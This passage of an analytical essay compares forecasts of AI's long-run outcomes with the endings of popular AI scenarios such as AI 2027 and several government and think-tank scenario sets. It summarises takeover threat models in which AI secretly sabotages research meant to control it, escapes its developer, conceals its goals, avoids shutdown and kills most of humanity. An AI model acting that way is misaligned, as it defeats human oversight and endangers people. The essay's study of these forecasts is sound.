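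The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

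A participant then suggested a survey that comes much closer to measuring the intermediate share. Both groups gave probabilities to ten mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100, plus "other". The table below sums the medians for the three kinds of extinction and for the two kinds of very low well-being.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI or its users | 15.5% | 0.06% |
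| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4 | 3% | 6.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI is never developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |
| Total | 91.5% | 78% |

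"Powerful AI" means AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Well-being means the average life evaluation in the world's median country, which was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7.

Medians need not add up to 100 percent, but dividing each by its group's total allows a rough comparison. If well-being above 8 counts as radical flourishing, the concerned group gave 37 percent to intermediate outcomes and the sceptics gave 81 percent. Compared with the sceptics, the concerned group gave a far higher probability to extinction and almost three times the probability to very high well-being. Its members expected AI to have extreme effects and were not simply more pessimistic.

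The 37 percent depends heavily on the threshold for flourishing. A median country above 8 would be a huge improvement, well beyond anything the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel expected by 2040, but some of those worlds might still be excellent versions of ordinary civilisation. If all of them were, the concerned group's intermediate share would be 79 percent and the sceptics' 99 percent. Each group had eleven people, selected for their opposing views, so these figures are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

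A sceptic with the pseudonym Blake told the organisers that people worried about AI find catastrophic futures much easier to imagine than benign ones, and that this inflates their forecasts. The survey supports only part of this. The concerned group readily gave probability to a very good future, but gave much less than the sceptics did to a future in which powerful AI is widely used and life is roughly as satisfying as it is now. Blake expected the other side to reply that almost any ambitious AI would seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, so catastrophic futures really are more likely.

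The sceptics gave powerful AI a median 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent, but they doubted that such AI would go on to run the world. They thought many important tasks might still need people even if AI could do 95 percent of cognitive work, and that robots might lag behind. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen instead, sceptics described AI that remains a tool with effects like those of the internet, AI agents that human institutions or other AIs keep under control, and a gradual merging of humans and machines. They also mentioned a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers.

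The two groups also disagreed widely about how fast change would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Every sceptic gave this a lower probability than every member of the concerned group.

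Participants disagreed less when the survey covered the next thousand years and included more kinds of harm. They estimated when AI would first cause extinction, halve the population, or bring well-being below 4.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

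Over the whole period, the groups put the chance of a very bad outcome at about 40 and 30 percent, so much of their disagreement was about timing. But they may have had different disasters in mind. Very bad outcomes included extinction, but also a halved population and widespread misery, which both count as intermediate here if humanity survives and stays in control. In the more detailed survey for 2100, these survivable disasters make up nearly all of the sceptics' probability of a very bad outcome, but only about a third of the concerned group's. There is no such breakdown for later centuries, so the sceptics' probability after 2100 could be mostly for extinction or mostly for lasting misery. Many participants also stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts this distant.

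### How accurate have the forecasters been?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
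|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Both assumptions had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that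 did not happen.

The superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities of extinction and were also the most wrong about AI progress. How much this should reduce confidence in intermediate outcomes depends on why they thought extinction was unlikely. If it was because they expected AI to improve slowly, they should now give extinction a higher probability.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The median AI expert gave 6 percent with the assumption and 2 percent without it. For extinction by 2200, the medians assuming AGI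 were 3 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for AI experts. Hadshar notes that the surveys defined extinction slightly differently, but superforecasters clearly saw more risk when they assumed AGI, though they still considered extinction unlikely.

The 2023 survey can be used to check the intermediate share in a similar way. Suppose fast progress rules out every future in which powerful AI is never developed or not widely used. If the remaining outcomes keep their relative probabilities, the sceptics' intermediate share falls from 81 to 69 percent, and the concerned group's falls from 37 to 24 percent. The sceptics' share stays high because most of their intermediate outcomes don't require AI to be weak. Underestimated progress is a strong reason to doubt that AI will change little, but a weaker reason to doubt that its effects will be intermediate in value.

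This check would fail if fast progress also made extreme outcomes more likely if powerful AI is developed. Forecasters who misjudged what AI could do may also have misjudged its consequences. The tournament's record doesn't settle this, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

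People who expected rapid progress did better at forecasting AI in 2025. Epoch AI compared the year's results with the predictions of its 421 volunteers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They underestimated AI's performance on cybersecurity tasks by 20 percentage points and overestimated it on a well-known programming test by 7. Their task was easier than that of the 2022 participants because they were forecasting only about a year ahead.

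The same people did worse at predicting AI's effects on the wider world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. The intermediate share depends mostly on AI's effects on society, which people seem to find harder to predict than its test scores, though one year of results is weak evidence about the long run.

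### The five worlds on Metaculus and Manifold

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people can forecast which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come about by 2050. The five include both extremes and the middle. When 230 people had made forecasts, the three worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues (AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia) had a combined probability of 63.6 percent.

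The figures have changed little since. A group of 245 Metaculus forecasters gave Futurama 30.6 percent, AI-Dystopia 24.4 percent and Singularia 19 percent. Metaculus listed only these three leading worlds. If AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse split the remainder in the same proportions as before, the intermediate worlds had about 66 percent in total. Another snapshot with the same number of forecasters gives about 67 percent on the same assumption.

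Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana, has two markets on the same five worlds. Each answer's price serves as its probability. Both markets end in 2150. The site's moderators will choose the winner of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* (the "moderators' market" in the table). The winner of *Which AI future will we get?* (the "creator's market") will be chosen by the person who created it.

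| Forecast | Fizzle | Futurama | Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Three intermediate worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 230 forecasters | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% | 63.6% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, 73 traders | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, 77 traders | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 55% |
| Manifold, creator's market, 44 traders | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 54% |
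| Manifold, creator's market, 51 traders | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Manifold, creator's market, 55 traders | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 57% |
| Manifold, creator's market, 69 traders | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 51% |

The probabilities of individual worlds are close to worthless. In the snapshots with the most traders, Paperclipalypse stood at 7 percent in one market and 30 percent in the other, although the question is essentially the same in both. In the creator's market, AI-Fizzle fell from 20 percent to 0.7 percent while the number of traders rose from 51 to 55. One trader can move a market this small a long way. In the moderators' market, a single purchase of 2,000 mana made up about a fifth of all trading.

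The total for the three intermediate worlds is steadier, at 50 to 57 percent in all six Manifold snapshots. That could be because traders who change their minds often switch from one intermediate world to another, but six snapshots of such small markets are too few to be sure.

As in the AI Impacts survey, three of the five answers are intermediate, so an even split would give them 60 percent. Metaculus is slightly above that and Manifold slightly below. The description of another Manifold market, about whether AI will turn out well, includes a warning that people may give a category more probability when it is split into many subcategories and another is left whole. This bias may have raised both the platforms' figures and those of AI researchers, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

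Manifold's markets run a century longer than the Metaculus question, which leaves more time for the world to reach an extreme and may explain part of the gap of about ten points between the platforms. But the two Manifold markets differ so much on which extreme is likelier that a gap of this size supports no strong conclusion.

### Why accuracy hardly pays

Ordinary prediction markets work because people who spot a wrong price can make money by correcting it, but in these markets they would have to wait until 2150. In the snapshots with the most traders, Singularia was priced at 38 in the moderators' market and 19 in the creator's. A trader who was sure that 38 was right could buy at 19 and, on average, double her mana, but over some 125 years that is a return of about 0.6 percent a year. One trader pointed out the duplicate market to anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years". The creator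 of the moderators' market acknowledges that 2050 and 2150 are both "too late for profit-seeking bets".

Traders can still profit sooner by selling at a higher price. When one user of the Manifold market asked what the point of betting was, another answered that bettors believe the perceived probability will rise. Such trading rewards predicting changes in opinion, which may have little to do with how AI develops. The creator of the other Manifold market calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when choosing the winner, so traders' opinions would help decide which of them were right. Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness, since it also rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

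Whoever makes the final decision will also have to interpret vague categories. Traders have asked whether a world war that stops AI development would count as AI-Fizzle, whether AI-driven inequality would count as AI-Dystopia, and what happens if there are several godlike AIs and only some are benevolent. Intermediate futures are especially hard to judge because they may have no obvious turning point. One trader thought the market would probably never be resolved, because AI would just keep improving life and no particular moment would mark the arrival of an "AI future".

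Extinction distorts the incentives more predictably, because nobody can collect a payout after it. Suppose a trader gives 50 percent to the intermediate worlds, 30 percent to Singularia and 20 percent to Paperclipalypse. If she cares only about winning mana she can use, she will ignore Paperclipalypse. The intermediate worlds then make up 50 of the remaining 80 points, so she should be willing to pay up to 62.5 percent of the payout for them. A market full of such traders would price extinction at zero and overstate the probability of the intermediate worlds.

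Paperclipalypse has traded as high as 30 percent, so evidently many traders don't think this way. They are probably stating their opinions or hoping to sell later. Metaculus forecasters don't buy and sell, but nobody would be left to give them credit for correctly predicting extinction either, and little money is at stake in the meantime. Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023), which has 56 questions about the long-term effects of AGI on humanity, offers no prize money. The platforms' figures are best treated as informal polls of a few hundred people interested in the subject.

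## How do the most widely read AI scenarios end?

Most of them end in catastrophe or something close to utopia. Nine of the best-known AI scenarios have ten endings between them. Three endings show extinction or permanent disempowerment, and four show radical flourishing. The other three are intermediate, but all come from works that stop while events are still moving fast.

The nine works came out between 2021 and mid-2026. Each follows a single future, sometimes with alternative endings, and has some evidence of a large audience, such as a visitor count, a place on a bestseller list, press coverage or a reaction in financial markets. The list leaves out novels, films and sets of contrasting scenarios. Nobody publishes comparable readership figures, so choosing the works took some judgement, and another person following the same rule might swap two or three. The list also leans towards works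 in English that people in AI safety discuss, which may exaggerate how common extreme endings are.

### The nine works

*AI 2027* tells one story up to October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to slow down AI development. The company's best AI seems to be secretly sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, humans keep control of superintelligence, and poverty and many diseases disappear.

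Two other works end in catastrophe. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, which the safety researcher Joshua Clymer posted on LessWrong in February 2025, a company loses control of its most capable model. The model kills most of humanity, and the few survivors have no say in their future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the details as guesswork and the ending as a prediction.

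The heads of two leading AI companies wrote much happier accounts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagines powerful AI compressing a century of medical progress into five to ten years, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI describes a milder future where intelligence and energy are abundant by the 2030s and science moves extraordinarily fast, but people still love their families and swim in lakes.

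In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the greatest human minds, and spend roughly a decade using that AI to make superintelligence safe. An annual dividend paid to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

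The three works with intermediate endings have little in common. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI could match human researchers by 2027, that the US government will take over its development, and that superintelligence will probably follow by the end of the decade. The essay is more an argument than a story, and leaves open whether things turn out well. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021) proceeds year by year. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but says in a note that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

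The third is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research with Alap Shah. It is written as a report from June 2028. AI works so well that companies lay off huge numbers of office workers, the workers stop spending, and loans that depended on their salaries go bad. Unemployment is above 10 percent and the stock market has lost more than a third of its value.

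| Work | Last date shown | Code | What the writers say about its likelihood | Sign of readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2035 | 1 | The likelier of the two endings; no figure | Almost a million visitors in a few weeks |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About 2030 | 2, arguably 3 | Less likely; no figure | Same |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | About 2027 | 1 | Not a prediction | Widely shared online; no figures |
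| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Undated | 1 | Close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | New York Times bestseller |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Early to mid-2030s | 2 | What could happen if things go right | Wide press coverage |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 2035 | 2, arguably 3 | Altman's expectation; no figure | Wide press coverage |
| *AI 2040* | 2040 | 2 | A recommendation | Coverage in the general press |
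| *Situational Awareness* | About 2030 | 3 | Human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible"; no figure for the ending | Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2026 | 3 or 4 | As realistic as Kokotajlo could make it | His most popular blog post at the time |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | June 2028 | 3 | A scenario, not a prediction | Reporters linked it to a fall in share prices |

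Code 1 means extinction or permanent disempowerment, 2 radical flourishing, 3 large change and 4 little change.

The evidence of readership varies widely in quality, and only *AI 2027* has a visitor count. For *AI 2040*, the evidence is that Axios reported on the plan before its release (*First look*, 2026), Semafor ran an article about it, and the economics writer Pethokoukis (2026) called it "buzzy" in passing. Clymer's story is the hardest to justify including. Without it, six of the remaining nine endings would be extreme.

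Two of the codes are debatable. Altman's 2035 could be read as a very successful version of ordinary civilisation, which would be coded as large change. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. The Iowa newspaper Cityview (2026) called it utopian, and Pethokoukis quotes its promise of an age "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". But a small committee controls the superintelligence and could use it to stay in power indefinitely. Alexander himself, in Astral Codex Ten, sums up the outcomes in *AI 2027* as "oligarchy or extinction", and a human oligarchy is coded as large change. If both endings were recoded as large change, five of the ten would be intermediate.

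Coding each story by its last date greatly changes how the race ending is classified. In late 2029, a few months before the killing starts, humans have already lost control, though most don't know it. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and people live on a luxurious basic income. Anyone who stopped reading there would classify the story as radical flourishing and could hardly tell it from the slowdown ending.

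### How AI 2027 came to have two extreme endings

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present, writing the first few months, and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. They say in the scenario that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

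Co-author Eli Lifland explained the second ending in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The team wanted to work out what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write a safer good ending, in which solving the technical problem takes much longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't come up with believable international politics that would allow such a long delay. The slowdown ending therefore depends on luck. The company gains only a few months, and its fix turns out to work, although the company can't be sure of this at the time.

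By the time the two endings diverge, the story already contains AI that is better than any human at AI research, is working against its makers, and is about to design its own successor. Few intermediate outcomes are possible from there. The outcome depends mostly on these premises, and a writer who rejected them could use the same step-by-step method and reach a very different ending. For example, a writer who thought that automated research would soon run into a shortage of computing power would probably conclude that humans would still control AI in 2030.

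The method is also biased against unlikely events. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step leaves all of them out, although some are bound to happen. Lifland gave Filan the example of something extraordinary that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The likeliest story for any one month omits it, but the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

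Many of the events left out would slow AI down. A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the crucial breakthroughs into the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team replied that this could well happen. They pointed out that if three such shocks each had a 30 percent chance, a story made of likely events would include none of them, even though at least one would probably occur. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 percent. A story told this way therefore tends to reach its extreme ending sooner than its writers expect.

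### How likely did the team think the story was?

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought it more likely than not that AGI would come later. Max Harms stresses this difference in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that is broadly sympathetic to the scenario.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI forecasts of two of the co-authors. Each median is the date by which that person thought there was an even chance of AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

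| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The date in the story was at first close to Kokotajlo's median and eleven years earlier than Lifland's. By publication, even Kokotajlo's median was later than that date. Lifland told Filan that changing the date would have taken a lot of work, and that the published timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. The scenario therefore does not simply illustrate the forecasts that accompany it.

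Several newspapers later reported that the group had postponed its prediction, but they compared its original most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by two to three years and Lifland's by three to four. Later in 2026, the group moved its forecasts earlier.

*AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending, though the team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland recalled putting the chance that an AI would develop the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because any precise guess about an AI's goals is likely to be wrong. He puts the chance that an AI in control would kill all humans at below 50 percent, and says that many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. He told Filan that keeping people alive would require very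 little of such an AI, and that it might care about them slightly.

This uncertainty does not affect the code for the race ending, because the outcome would still be extreme if the AI spared humanity but kept permanent control. But the story's writers gave its most memorable event, the killing of nearly everyone in 2030, roughly a 50% chance even after a takeover.

A bet gives another rough indication of the *AI 2027* team's confidence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate by April 2028 than *What 2026 Looks Like* had been. The team stood to win $800 or lose $100, so the bet was worth taking if they had better than a one in nine chance of winning. The team member who announced the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about accepting it and said they were basically giving money away. The earlier story was hard to match because Kokotajlo had predicted,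 more than a year before ChatGPT, AI that reasons step by step in text, sweeping American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

Much of this detail disappeared as the story spread. Semafor described *AI 2027* as a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it" if AI progress continues unchecked, omitting the second ending. Lifland told Filan that the title made people focus on the exact year more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median forecast.

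### Did AI 2027 ignore the alternatives?

The best-known complaint comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the AI 2027 team neither describes other scenarios nor estimates how likely they are. He calls the result a vivid nightmare dressed up as science, and suspects that the team started with the nightmare and worked to make it seem plausible. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the scenario has two endings and says he is discussing the darker one.

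Marcus is mostly right about what the team published. The team says it explored many other branches while writing, but it published only two, which separate very late. Neither shows progress stalling in 2026, or AI becoming very capable without ever turning against its makers. The supplements do consider other dates. As Marcus notes, all the forecasters consulted about superhuman coding allowed that it might come much later, possibly after 2050, but a reader of the main story could easily miss this.

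The suspicion about motive is harder to support. The team says it wrote forwards from the present with no ending in mind. Outsiders cannot check this, but it fits with the abandoned drafts and the second ending, which a team intent only on frightening people would have had little reason to write.

Marcus also tries to show how unlikely the story is. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, and multiplies the probabilities to get about one in 26 billion. That result depends almost entirely on his assumptions. If each development had an 80 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, all eight would occur 17 percent of the time. The developments surely aren't independent, since AI that programs better than any human would greatly raise the chance of AI that does research better than any human. Even a correct calculation would cover only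 this route to an AI takeover, and the probability of a takeover includes every other route too.

Some of his doubts about the near future also now look mistaken. In 2025 Marcus expected AI agents to remain unreliable demonstrations for years. A year later, Astral Codex Ten credited *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026. That prediction came from the early part of the story, which the team had always been much more confident about than the rest. Its success is little evidence of how AI would behave once it was far more capable than people.

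The *AI 2027* team responded to the charge of ignoring alternatives by asking other people to write them. It offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones, and in the foreword to the printable version it especially invited scenarios from people who disagree. Lifland told Filan in August 2026 that he was disappointed by how few good scenarios had appeared, given the attention the original received, and that the entries weren't as exciting as the team had hoped.

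Some alternatives appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog, including Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* in January 2026. Another scenario writer there told a commenter that a main difference from *AI 2027* was a stronger reaction from the public and government, after job losses and a serious AI incident. Alternatives like these change the politics or the number of AIs but still assume very powerful AI. Sceptics like Marcus, who would change that premise, have mostly written criticism rather than scenarios.

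### Do the writers depict what they expect?

Scenarios and forecasts may differ partly because scenario writers think extreme outcomes are more likely than other people do. There is good evidence that many of the writers do think this. In 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9 percent.

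Forecasts from the people worried about AI in Rosenberg and colleagues' project allow a rough test of the explanation. That group gave intermediate outcomes a probability of about 37 percent, if very high well-being counts as flourishing. Ten endings written in proportion to the group's beliefs would include about four intermediate ones, compared with about seven for AI researchers in general. The actual number is three, or five on the more generous coding, which looks closer to the worried group's beliefs. But ten hand-picked endings can't establish much, and the worried group was forecasting the year 2100, decades after most of these stories stop.

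A stronger objection is that the writers didn't choose endings according to how likely they thought them. Clymer introduces his story as his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect AI to progress so quickly or be so hard to control. Amodei set out to describe what the world gains if the dangers are avoided, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, present *AI 2040* as his proposal, not his prediction. Kokotajlo has helped write one story that ends in extinction and two that end well, with no sign that his beliefs swung from one extreme to the other in between.

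Alexander also fits the simple version of the explanation poorly. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about a third, so he presumably thought humanity would probably avoid one. He still helped write the race ending, as well as the slowdown ending.

Most of these writers believe that AI's effects will be enormous, whether good or bad, and the worried group's forecasts follow the same pattern. The same people can therefore write both kinds of extreme ending without contradicting themselves.

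But even someone who gives intermediate outcomes a fair amount of probability has reason to leave them out, because a single story can have only one ending, or perhaps two. The worried group gave intermediate outcomes a total of 37 percent, less than it gave very high well-being. If everyone with those forecasts wrote one story and ended it with the most likely broad class of outcome, none of the stories would have an intermediate ending.

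Writers also prefer futures that seem urgent. Lifland told Filan that his median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but that he sees roughly a one in five chance of it taking ten years or more. He finds these slower futures plausible, but says they are sometimes harder to analyse and feel less pressing because people would have time to deal with problems as they came up. Similarly, Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI is heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of his argument matters much. A slow future need not be an intermediate one, but both men think such futures are possible and see little need to write about them.

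The writers' beliefs therefore explain part of the pattern, mainly why so many scenarios assume AI will transform everything within a few years. How a scenario ends depends less on those beliefs than on whether its writer wants to warn, reassure or recommend a policy.

Citrini Research's scenario found a large audience without an extreme ending. Its AI is also extremely capable, which causes an economic crisis. But the scenario was written for investors, who care about share prices over the next year or two, so it stops in 2028 with the economy in trouble and humans still in charge. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has an intermediate ending because he stopped before the part he found hardest to write. Readers can infer little from either ending about how good or bad the writer expects the long run to be.

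## Which published scenarios depict intermediate worlds, and how large is the gap?

Intermediate worlds are common in scenario sets, which present several contrasting futures so that people can test plans against each one. In two recent sets, 13 of the 15 endings are intermediate, compared with three of the ten endings in the most widely read single storylines. The mismatch with the forecasts therefore seems to be more in what people read than in what writers have produced. But most of the scenarios with intermediate endings stop by 2030, and scenarios that run past 2030 usually end at an extreme.

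### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. All five begin in mid-2025 and differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many companies or governments control the best systems.

| Scenario and ending | Last date | The world at that date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | Early 2029 | AI shares have crashed, but AI is a cheap and popular tool | 4 |
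| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Mid-2029 | Automated hacking is rife and people trust little online | 3 |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | 2029 | AI does about 40% of American cognitive work; the gains are very unequal | 3 |
| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | 2029 | Three companies can force governments to abandon regulations | 3 |
| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | Late 2032 | The world economy grows by 7% a year under an AI treaty | 3, arguably 2 |
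| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | Mid-2031 | The US and China start to break away from a partial pause | 3 |
| Arms Race: Hot War | Mid-2028 | The US and China are at war and close to using nuclear weapons | 3 |
| Arms Race: Multipolar World | Late 2029 | Three rival blocs keep an uneasy truce | 3 |
| Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution | Late 2032 | Scarcity is over and AI runs most things | 2 |
| Take-off: Loss of Control | 2196 | AI rules; 220 million people survive in enclaves | 1 |

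Code 1 again means extinction or permanent disempowerment, code 2 means radical flourishing, code 3 means large change and code 4 means little change. By this coding, eight of the ten endings are intermediate.

Licensed Utopia is the most debatable of the eight. A few licensed companies build extremely powerful AI, medicine and materials science advance rapidly, and families get used to having more leisure. But unemployment is rising in some regions, many people worry about the companies' power, and a hostile state has just tried to steal their technology. The scenario looks like a very good version of ordinary civilisation, but a reader who considers it radical flourishing would lower the count to seven.

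Hot War is intermediate only because of where the story stops. When it ends, automated weapons on both sides are retaliating within seconds, and the United States has warned that it will treat another strike on its data centres as a nuclear first strike. The Centre for Future Generations originally assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Outside experts convinced its researchers that a long standoff was also possible, so they wrote Multipolar World as a second ending.

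Both take-off endings are extreme, however one classifies them. In The Cognitive Revolution, people are healthier, safer and richer than ever, but the AI systems no longer act only in humanity's interest, so the ending could also count as disempowerment. In Loss of Control, the survivors live comfortably as long as they never try to leave.

Only A Bright Winter comes close to little change, and coding it that way understates the change it depicts. The overview of the set, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even widespread use of existing AI would change work and culture. By 2029 in A Bright Winter, doctors in some regions use AI to help with diagnoses and are learning to double-check its recommendations, and tens of millions of people have digital companions. The scenario would still count as intermediate if it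 were coded as large change.

The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for their relevance to policy, so they are not a sample of likely futures. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which allow 512 combinations of answers. It discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and decided against giving probabilities. One group it discarded described a fairly benign intermediate world, in which anyone could download powerful AI but there was no large-scale misuse. It left this group out "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

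Some of the same people work on both sets of scenarios and single storylines. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts the Centre consulted, and its researchers drew on Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* when planning their own scenarios. So the contrast between the two kinds of scenario can't be entirely due to separate groups with opposite beliefs.

### Five futures for the British government

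The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the world in 2030 that British policymakers can test their plans against.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI handles routine digital work but adds little to economic growth | 4 |
| Open Frontier | Cheap, open AI spreads opportunity, and attackers outpace defenders | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | AI could do most remote work, people stay involved, and the economy booms | 3 |
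| Transformation Economy | AI displaces a large share of office workers and most profits go abroad | 3 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and conceals its goals | 3, arguably 1 |

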